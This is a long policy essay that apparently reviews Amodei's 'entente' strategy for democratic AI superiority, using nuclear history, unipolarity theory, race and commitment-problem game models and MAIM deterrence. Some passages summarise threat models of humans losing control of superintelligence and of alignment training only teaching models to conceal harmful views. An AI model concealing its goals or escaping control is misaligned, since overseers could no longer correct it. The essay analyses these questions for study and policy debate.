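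The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A better American offer might not have prevented any of this. Zaidi and Dafoe think that mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and weak support in both the United States and the Soviet Union would have defeated almost any plan for international control.

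### A real lead that produced no settlement

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but this did not make the Soviet Union accept its terms. Communists took over Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin, who did not shoot down the planes supplying the city or send the Red Army into Western Europe.

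Strategists distinguish between deterring an opponent from doing something and compelling him to do something. The atomic monopoly may have deterred, but it did not compel. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that advocates of nuclear superiority routinely confuse the two and treat weapons meant to prevent catastrophe as a way to extract concessions. They usually cite crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Chinese-Soviet border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, and the paper disputes their reading of each.

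The entente strategy would use AI for both deterrence and compulsion. Military superiority that protects democracies from attack would be deterrence, and the American nuclear monopoly offers some evidence that this could work. Persuading China to "give up competing with democracies" would be compulsion, even if the coalition also offered benefits, and the monopoly is evidence against its working.

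It is only one case, though, and it differs from AI in ways that point in both directions. Some of them help Amodei:

- **The monopoly was thin.** With so few bombs, American planners could not be sure of winning a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. A coalition with ten times China's compute could run its AI on a large scale from the start, although it would still have to build the weapons.
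- **Nuclear weapons have a ceiling.** Once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a lead in AI could go on paying off after a nuclear lead would not.
- **Bombs do not design better bombs.** AI already helps to build better AI, which could let the leader pull away.

Other differences make the coalition's position worse than Truman's. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the American lead in AI is probably less than a year. Truman's government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so Baruch could offer to hand them over. An American president who wanted to trade access to the best AI would need Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree, or a law that forced them to.

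The coalition might also not know when its lead had ended. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior officials did not believe the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that AI will offer any equivalent. Companies publish models that outsiders can test, so governments have a rough idea of what their rivals can do, but a laboratory that kept its best system secret would leave no comparable physical evidence. An offer that depends on one side being clearly stronger will work poorly if the sides disagree about who is ahead.

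The two cases may be most alike in the order of their steps. Moscow would have had to open its territory to inspectors before the United States gave up any bombs, and it had no reason to believe that Washington would then keep its side of the bargain. Under the entente strategy, China would have to stop competing with an opponent that already had military superiority. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to address this problem by putting some of the dangerous plants on the weaker side's territory. The equivalent would be large datacenters full of advanced chips in China, which Amodei wants to prevent.

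Ferguson, by contrast, thinks China has a reason to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, whereas the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up in the 1970s. His own history gives reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946 and preferred to catch up. He also thinks the United States today has much less self-restraint than Truman's government showed, which would make American promises harder to trust.

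The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might make the world more stable. In an interview included in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he points out that the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs was when one country had a monopoly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the United States used both bombs to end a world war already under way, and then used no more in war during the remaining four years of its monopoly.

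### Atoms for Peace

Amodei himself chose Atoms for Peace as the model for the carrot in his strategy. President Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations in December 1953, when the Soviet Union also had the bomb, in the address that appears in Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953). In the passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, so that scientists everywhere could work on peaceful uses.

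Eisenhower also had a competitive motive. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. But he invited Moscow to take part from the beginning, whereas Amodei would bring in the main adversary last. The Soviet Union became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

Many governments wanted what Eisenhower was offering. An American statement from the 1950s, in a collection of nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, mentions atomic cooperation agreements with 39 nations. The United States hoped the agreements would win it friends, but a country did not need to support democracy to get one. The recipients included Franco's Spain, apartheid South Africa, Iran under the Shah and Pakistan. Their main obligation was to use the technology peacefully.

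Some countries used civilian nuclear help to develop weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received such help were more likely to pursue weapons, especially if they faced military threats. But Atoms for Peace also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors now check civilian plants, and to the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

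The lesson for the coalition is to be careful about sharing technology that works equally well for peaceful and harmful purposes. A reactor can produce electricity or plutonium, and a datacenter full of advanced chips can discover drugs or plan cyberattacks. Amodei's later distinction between the products of AI, which even authoritarian countries could buy, and the chips that make them takes account of this. The coalition would also have an advantage that Eisenhower lacked, because an American company can cut off a customer who uses its models through the internet, whereas nobody could take back the plutonium in India. But this gives governments a reason not to depend on such models.

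### Primacy after the Cold War

The columnist Charles Krauthammer named the period after the Cold War in "The Unipolar Moment", which *Foreign Affairs* published as the Soviet Union was falling apart. He argued that the United States was the only superpower, with its Western allies alongside it, and rejected the common expectation that power would now spread among several countries. He wanted the United States to lead by "unashamedly laying down the rules of world order and being prepared to enforce them". He called the period a moment because he expected other countries to become America's equals in perhaps a generation.

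Amodei's position is close to Krauthammer's. He wrote in 2024 that democracies need to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world. He thought a clear advantage was worth seeking even if only temporary, though he hoped it might become durable. He gives America less authority than Krauthammer does, since the coalition as a whole would write the rules.

In March 1992 *The New York Times* reported on a leaked draft of the Pentagon's Defense Planning Guidance, a document that tells the armed forces what to prepare for. Officials working under Paul Wolfowitz had written that America's first objective was to prevent a new rival from emerging. They wanted to discourage even advanced industrial countries, in effect Germany and Japan, from challenging American leadership. The draft caused an outcry, and the Pentagon rewrote it with more emphasis on allies. Amodei also wants to hold back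 a potential rival, but he would strengthen America's allies by having members of his coalition share chips and chip-making machines freely.

The political scientist William Wohlforth made the theoretical case for American primacy in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). He argued that American dominance would be peaceful and durable because the United States led in every component of power, including wealth, military strength and technology. No country could catch up soon, he thought, so none would fight for first place, and governments were unlikely to misjudge who would win a war. Oceans also protected the United States, whereas a challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it threatened America.

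The last point still helps the coalition, since Japan, India and others have their own reasons to worry about China. The rest of Wohlforth's argument does not apply. It depends on a lead so wide that competing looks pointless, and a lead of a few months in one technology is not that wide. Amodei could use the argument only if AI had already given the coalition a wide lead in everything else, and by then the strategy would have succeeded.

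### Do the standard criticisms of primacy apply?

Christopher Layne answered Krauthammer in "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993). He argued that states build up their strength against a dominant power even when it means well, because they cannot be sure it always will. He added that economies grow at different speeds, so the leader's advantage shrinks. New great powers had risen within about 50 years of France's dominance in 1660 and Britain's in 1860, and Layne expected new powers to rival the United States between 2000 and 2010.

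His prediction was early and only partly right. Germany and Japan, which he thought likely to become rivals, remained U.S. allies, but China did become a rival. The foreword to Ashford and Lee (2025), in *New Visions for Grand Strategy*, a Stimson Center essay collection, states that the period of American predominance is ending.

This record suggests that countries with a place in the leader's system may not resist it, but a country outside it probably will. That supports building a coalition with real benefits for its members, but it also makes it hard to see why China would react calmly to an announced plan to stay ahead of it. Arena Magazine asks how China and "every other country on Earth" would respond to an explicit American bid for lasting hegemony through AI, and Amodei's 2024 essay does not answer. A defender could reply that the great powers Layne describes took decades to rise,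 while AI might settle the balance of power in a few years. But China started building its own chip industry well before powerful AI existed, so its response is already under way.

In "Unrest Assured" (2011), Nuno Monteiro accepted that a world with one superpower has no wars between great powers, but argued that it has plenty of smaller ones, because a weak country that opposes the superpower has no strong ally to protect it. Such a country cannot trust the superpower to leave it alone, so it may resist or try to get nuclear weapons, and nobody can restrain the superpower from attacking. The first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's total time at war.

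This criticism applies more strongly to the coalition than to the America that Monteiro wrote about, because a superpower that fights with drones has less reason to worry about casualties. The 2026 war with Iran already looks like the kind of conflict he described. Ferguson cites a Pentagon statement that American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to select them, though he thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance. The United States killed Iran's supreme leader and destroyed much of its military. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, a few drone attacks and mines, and in June Ferguson wrote that the American navy could not reopen it without unacceptable losses.

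Amodei's conditions for coalition members don't protect against the problem Monteiro raises, because they mainly restrict what governments do to their own people. A rule about when members may use AI against weaker countries outside the coalition would address it more directly.

The record after 1991 is mixed for Amodei. The major powers did not fight each other directly, and much of central and eastern Europe became democratic and joined NATO and the European Union, largely because membership was worth having. This may be the best historical evidence for the carrot in his strategy. Attempts to spread democracy by force went much worse. Emma Ashford's foreword to Ashford and Lee lists Iraq, Afghanistan and democracy promotion among the perceived failures of the period, and adds that American voters increasingly reject the idea of a global liberal project. Ashford favors a more modest foreign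 policy, but her point about voters matters to Amodei regardless, because his coalition would need the United States to keep its promises through several elections.

### Leaders who limit themselves

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offered an answer to the problem of trust in *After Victory* (2001). He studied what the strongest countries did after major wars, and argued that a winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit its own power. Limiting its power can be in the winner's interest, because it gives up some advantages while it is strongest in return for rules that will still favour it after it has declined. Weaker countries accept because they get a say and some protection from exploitation. Ikenberry's main example was the system of alliances and economic institutions that the United States built after 1945. He thought democracies were better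 at this because other countries can see their debates and lobby them.

Ikenberry's argument is probably the best theoretical case for the entente. It suits a lead that may be brief, since a coalition that expects to lose its lead should write the rules while it still has one. The coalition that Amodei described in June goes some way toward this, with sovereign members, common safety standards and mutual defence. But it still has no voting rules, no court and nothing that would bind the United States if its allies disagreed with it, and in Ikenberry's account those are the parts that made American promises believable.

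The order of 1945 included America's friends but left out the Soviet Union, so it does not show that a rival would accept the rules. America's lead was also huge and lasted for decades. If China, by contrast, caught up a year after signing an agreement, it would keep to it only while the terms suited it as an equal.

In 2006, Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed something even closer to Amodei's coalition in a report for Princeton University called *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*. Members of their Concert of Democracies would hold free elections, maintain independent courts and promise not to use force against one another. If governments could not reform the United Nations, the Concert might authorise military action by a large majority vote. Ikenberry and Slaughter also wanted the liberal democracies as a group to stay militarily predominant, almost the same goal as Amodei's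 "robust military superiority" for a coalition.

No government carried out earlier proposals for a league of democracies. John McCain proposed one during his 2008 presidential campaign, which he lost. Large democracies such as India, Brazil and South Africa had little wish to join a bloc that would annoy China or Russia. When President Biden invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy in 2021, they made pledges but created no organisation with any power.

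Amodei's coalition would offer its members chips, AI and protection as well as the company of other democracies, which is more than the Concert could offer. But these benefits would also change who wanted to join. The Concert required free elections, and Amodei's 2026 conditions include safeguards against AI-powered repression. A country attracted mainly by chips may do the minimum to qualify, and the coalition would have to decide how much that mattered.

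### What "eternal 1991" means

Francis Fukuyama, whose "dreams" Amodei wants to realise, argued in "The End of History?" (1989) and his 1992 book that liberal democracy had no serious competitor left as an idea, not that democracies would win because they were stronger. He expected wars and crises to continue and many countries to take a long time to become democratic. He thought science pushed countries towards capitalism, since they needed modern technology to grow rich and defend themselves, and people's wish for recognition as equals pushed them towards democracy.

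In 2024 Amodei rejected Fukuyama's argument about technology. He saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", and thought it might well help autocrats. He therefore replaced Fukuyama's argument about ideas with one about power, at least at first. He argued that democracies must get ahead, and that only then might AI favour democracy everywhere, because people would be healthier and richer and autocrats could no longer censor information.

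At the end of the same essay he sounds much more like Fukuyama. He writes that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy eventually lead to democracy, and that humanity was already heading there, "at least as a statistical tendency". The two passages are consistent if people tend towards democracy in the long run but AI could stop them from getting there. The coalition would then only have to use its lead to prevent that, which is less ambitious than making the whole world democratic.

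The "eternal" in Amodei's "eternal 1991" is harder to defend. Fukuyama came to think that history could not end while science continued, since new technology might change what people are and what governments can do to them. He had biotechnology in mind, but Amodei's own fear of permanent AI-powered dictatorship is a fear of the same kind of change. It is odd to expect such a disruptive technology to keep politics as it was in 1991.

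The events of 1991 are also a mixed precedent. They show that a nuclear superpower can give up a global contest without losing a war, which is what the coalition hopes for. But Soviet leaders did so mainly because of economic failure, reform and nationalism at home, and Western pressure was only one influence among several. The aftermath should worry Amodei more. Russia accepted something like his bargain in the 1990s, when it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and joined the G7 group of rich democracies, making it the G8. The bargain held only while Russia was weak and its leaders wanted it, and in 2014 Russia seized Crimea.

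### Aschenbrenner and the "dominance doctrine"

The contemporary argument closest to the entente strategy is in *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, four months before Amodei's essay. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to automate AI research, which would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He argued that the American government would have to run the effort itself, as it had run the Manhattan Project. In his plan, a close alliance of democracies would build the technology and share its peaceful benefits with other countries, including non-democracies, that did not try to build their own.

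*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups and places both Aschenbrenner and Amodei in the "dominance doctrine". This doctrine holds that whoever first automates AI research will gain a growing lead, turn it into new weapons, and become able to neutralise every rival's defences easily. The other two are "replacement", which expects AI to take over much human work without overturning world politics, and "extinction", which expects people to lose control of superintelligence. One of the paper's four writers, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so the four are not neutral about these views.

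The description fits Aschenbrenner well. He wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. It fits the Amodei of 2024 less well. In a footnote to his essay that year, he expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because many things besides intelligence limit progress. He moved closer to the doctrine in 2026, when he warned of a runaway advantage. Amadori and colleagues also say the doctrine's central belief is that people will be able to control superintelligence, and Amodei has never been confident of that. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

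They also note that some believers in dominance hope to avoid a disabling strike by getting far enough ahead to negotiate from strength. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope for this, but they would offer their adversaries different things. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would promise China that it would not interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules on safety. Amodei wants democracies to set the terms partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries".

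China's leaders would find Aschenbrenner's offer much easier to accept. But it would leave more than a billion people under a government with ever better tools for controlling them, which is what Amodei most wants to prevent. The bargain he proposed in 2024 may not prevent this either, because it asks adversaries only to stop competing with the democracies. Amodei does not say in the 2024 essay whether the coalition should prefer a settlement China would sign or one that protected people inside China, if it had to choose.

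## Would pursuing the lead make war or a reckless race more likely?

The strategy could fail long before the coalition is able to offer China a bargain. Both sides might rush so much that they lose control of the AI they build, or a country that expects to fall behind might attack while it still can. Critics often mention these dangers together, but a longer lead over China could make a careless race less likely and an attack more likely.

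### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, made the best-known argument about racing in *The Hopium Wars*. He distinguishes an ordinary arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.

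The argument depends on whether companies build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark, who defines AGI as AI that does essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, expects that they will, and how many years it takes makes no difference to him. He thinks most research on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, only teaches models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The most capable systems also combine a language model with memory, tools and other programs, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive.

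Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thinks any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real plan would have reason to publish it, so that if a rival won the race, the rival could control its AI. This is a clever point, but a company might keep its methods private because they reveal how it trains its models. The lack of a complete plan also doesn't show that a collection of partial methods will fail.

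Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI, but thinks careful companies can probably avoid it. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. If, for example, the entente raised the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 30, someone who thought the two outcomes about equally bad would support it. Tegmark would reject these numbers, because he thinks loss of control is the likely result of scaling quickly, whoever does it.

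Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and use to accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and allow any tool that met them. The riskiest systems would need numerical guarantees. Regulators already require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and Tegmark would put AGI on hold until companies could guarantee something similar. They would need the guarantee before releasing AGI or, for the most dangerous kinds, before developing it.

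He does not think this has to start with a treaty. The United States and China would each adopt standards to protect themselves from their own companies. They could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. He thinks tool AI could bring most of the benefits people want from AGI, and that the rest would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

One strength of the plan is that neither country has to trust the other at the start. But a government would adopt such a rule out of self-interest only if it agreed with Tegmark about the danger. One that thought its engineers could control AGI would see the rule as giving up the lead. The standard would also be harder to apply to AI than to jet engines, because regulators have records of millions of flights and nobody has comparable data on an AI that does not exist yet. Unless someone invents a new way to measure the risk,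 the standard would in practice be a ban. Another reader objected that the winning move is to reach an agreement, which is different from simply declining to play.

### When would two countries race?

In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple game to work out when that agreement is possible. Two countries choose, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they have an equal chance of getting AGI. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, *x*.

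A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what the United States would receive if each country loses 10 from the risk, and if each loses 25.

| United States | China | US payoff if risk costs 10 | US payoff if risk costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
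| Accelerates | Baseline | 66 | 51 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

If the extra risk lowers each country's payoff by 10, the United States does better by accelerating whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 50, although both could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the extra risk lowers each country's payoff by 25, the United States prefers the baseline as long as it expects China to keep to it. But it still accelerates if it expects China to, because the world then faces the extra risk anyway.

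Even two governments that fear AI might therefore race, if each expects the other to. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for each country to check what the other is doing. Tegmark would dispute the value of *A*, because if nobody can control AGI, the winner gets nothing that the loser doesn't. *A* then equals *B*, and there is nothing to gain by accelerating. Much of the disagreement about the entente is about the size of *A* − *B*.

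Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a country will keep to the baseline as long as doing so earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline must earn 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, when it would matter most.

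The model assumes that the countries are alike and agree about the risks, and that the danger is the same whether one of them accelerates or both do. It also leaves out sabotage, which Root (2026) includes in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but in his basic model each does best by sabotaging the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first make this worse. Like Abraham and colleagues, he finds that a large enough shared danger, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

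Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of people who favour a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), namely that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that on these assumptions a race is so dangerous that each country would prefer restraint, as long as it trusted the other to hold back too. They call this a trust dilemma.

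Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other did. Their argument needs the 2 to go to the country that races, as assumed here. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* then expects 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This supports their claim that checks on an agreement would not have to be perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%.

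Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build ASI if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. Holding back is then twice as dangerous as going ahead. This is probably the simplest defence of the entente against Tegmark. Katzke and Futerman reply that the 20% depends partly on what the United States does, since China might also hold back if it expected America to. But the defence still holds if China would go ahead regardless.

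### Is a wide lead safer than a close race?

Defenders of the strategy can also argue that a long lead reduces the pressure to race. Suppose we change the example from RAND's model so that the coalition is far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of getting AGI first at the baseline pace and a 98% chance if it accelerates. Accelerating then gains it only 0.03 × 80, or 2.4. If China can raise its chance from 5% to 10% by accelerating, it gains 4. Both gains are less than the cost of 10, so neither side accelerates, although the same stakes trapped two equal countries in a race.

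This only works if the leader uses its lead for safety. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. One of them, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, gives reasons to doubt that a leader would use its lead this way. He points out that outside testing of new models typically lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

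American companies were cutting these corners while the United States was ahead of China. They were competing with one another, and a lead over China does not end that competition. For a long lead to give people time to make AI safe, the coalition would also have to stop its own companies from racing.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same collection that moving quickly could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. AGI could then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold and how others would interpret their actions. But she wants rivals to be able to observe this fast progress, for example through published tests and measurements of computing power. A coalition that wanted to keep a lead would have reasons to hide its best models,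 so her argument supports speed more than it supports the entente.

### Attack by a rival that is falling behind

A country that has little chance of winning the race might try to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think this puts the United States in a dilemma. If rivals can steal research from an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), they can keep up, and the project does not produce a lasting lead. If they can't, they may attack the project before it succeeds, because they expect ASI to leave them defenceless. They might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not start a full nuclear war in response.

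They consider three ways for the United States to escape:

- Its rivals might not realise how important ASI is. But the United States would then have much less reason to race them.
- It might hide how far it had got. They think this is unlikely to work, because rivals could watch its datacenters, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But this requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

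The coalition needs a large lead to have time for caution, but that lead would leave its rival with no hope of winning, so a wider lead is not necessarily safer.

The dilemma is less clear-cut than this, since a shortage of chips could keep China behind even if it stole a model. But a rival that cannot catch up by stealing has fewer peaceful options, which makes an attack a more serious possibility. Katzke and Futerman also assume that ASI brings a sudden and decisive advantage. If AI gives the coalition only moderate and temporary superiority, its rivals have much less reason to risk a war.

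They think Amodei's words give China and Russia reason for alarm, because he called for "robust military superiority" that might lead to an "eternal 1991". A Russian or Chinese official could reasonably remember 1991 as the year a nuclear superpower ceased to exist. But a phrase in an essay is weak evidence of American policy, and officials in Beijing would probably care more about chip controls and military spending.

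### The commitment problem

The coalition could try to prevent an attack by promising its rivals a good future, which was the purpose of the carrot in Amodei's 2024 plan. But a promise from a country that is about to become much stronger is hard to believe. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which James Fearon of Stanford University described in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Two countries may both prefer a peaceful deal to war, but if one is growing stronger, it may demand better terms later. Fearing this, the other may fight now, even though both would have been better off if the growing country could have bound itself to keep the deal.

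Suppose two countries share benefits worth 1 in each period, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. Having everything forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. If the rival goes to war now, it has a 40% chance of getting everything, and the war lowers its payoff by 0.1 per period, win or lose. War is therefore worth (0.4 − 0.1) × 10, or 3.0, to the rival.

If the rival waits, it can get at most all of today's benefits, worth 1, and then a share *s* of the benefits from the next period on, worth 9*s* today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9*s*. The rival does better by fighting if this is less than 3.0, which happens when *s* is below two ninths, or about 22%. Even if the coalition gave its rival everything today, the rival would still fight if it expected only a tenth of the benefits later.

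The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of war now | Future share needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3.0 | 22% |
| Rival has a 50% chance of winning | 4.0 | 33% |
| Rival has a 20% chance of winning | 1.0 | None |
| War costs the rival 0.3 per period | 1.0 | None |
| Rival gets only half the benefits today | 3.0 | 28% |

The rival also has to believe the promise. Suppose the coalition offers it half of all future benefits, but the rival expects to get only 5% if the coalition breaks its word. It will choose peace if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the coalition will keep the promise. If the coalition offers only a quarter, the rival must be at least 86% sure. A more generous offer can therefore make up for some mistrust.

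The 2024 version of the strategy does badly by this measure, because the coalition makes its offer to its worst adversaries last, when it would have the least reason to be generous. Amodei's later suggestion that authoritarian countries could have AI-developed medicines is more reassuring, but medicines do not protect a government from a stronger army. He has also considered whether the world can accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. China's leaders would count losing power as losing nearly everything, so even a large share of the economic benefits might be worth almost nothing to them.

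Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, writes in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that rewards tend to work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much to gain by breaking the deal. This suggests the coalition could make its promise more believable by starting trade in AI products early, while China still has something to offer in return.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building AI chips that help enforce promises between countries. A separate processor on each chip would let other countries verify what the chip had done and could rule out some future uses. They discuss using such chips to guarantee a balance of power or a country's sovereignty. Each side would need to trust the processors, so the scheme would involve joint design, inspectors in factories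 and close examination of random samples. Examining one chip in a thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. The coalition would have to accept such limits on its own AI while it was ahead, a requirement Amodei's plan does not mention.

A rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's promises. Fearon, in his paper for the collection, thinks AI is unlikely to remove that guarantee. He notes that North Korea can deter an invasion without a powerful ally, despite its tiny economy. If missile defences improved greatly, a nuclear power could smuggle weapons into its enemy's country. Fearon therefore sees little reason for governments to race at great cost or to attack one another's AI projects. If he is right, the future share in the example stays well above 22% whatever the coalition does, and a coalition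 that wants to avoid war has a strong reason to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think governments could use the threat of attack to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to become dominant through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the datacenters. Each country knows this, so none tries to dominate. The executive summary, published on the forum LessWrong as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, warns that a race for dominance through AI endangers all states.

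Their wider strategy also includes keeping chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive, so it resembles the entente in some respects. But MAIM would limit the coalition's lead, because China would tolerate an American advantage only until it began to look decisive. Schmidt also co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, and someone can support both proposals if the democratic advantage stays moderate.

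The risk that a lead would provoke sabotage depends on AI progress being fast enough to frighten governments but slow enough for them to react. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the main reason to expect this danger. Recursive self-improvement could quickly make a small lead large enough for the leader to interfere with its rivals' projects. But the same speed would make sabotage harder to time, because a government would have to notice the change inside another country's datacenters, decide that it was serious and act, perhaps within months.

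The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because mutual assured destruction threatens only a country that attacks, whereas MAIM threatens a country for doing research. No clear line separates a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model, so two governments could disagree in good faith about which one a project was. Sabotage would also usually delay a project without ending it, so the attacker might have to repeat it.

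Mueller thinks it would be hard to keep American AI vulnerable enough for the threat to work, because the industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs to several private companies. A government cannot easily leave its datacenters open to Chinese attack, as a reassurance to China, while protecting them from everyone else. He had already examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In his later paper, he notes that a threat to retaliate in kind might not deter a country that was losing the race, which might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen".

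Another RAND researcher, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM "compelling" but would rely on restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This seems to me the better way to avoid war, although MAIM may still describe what governments would do if reassurance failed.

### What would make an attack less likely?

Mueller stresses that a rival's beliefs matter more than what AI can really do. China might attack because it wrongly thought America was about to gain a decisive advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises with simulated crises, in which players who believed in a large first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. This is only tentative support for Mueller's point, because people in an exercise do not risk real cities.

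He therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. This advice is awkward for Amodei, who wants to persuade Americans to take the danger seriously. Chinese officials can read his essays too, and the more they believe him, the more reason they have to act early.

Mueller describes three ways a country can discourage attacks: protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards. Protection is expensive, and attackers can look for undefended targets. Threats work poorly against sabotage that the country cannot trace, and rewards depend on trust. The methods can also undermine one another, because the forces needed for retaliation may look like preparations for an attack.

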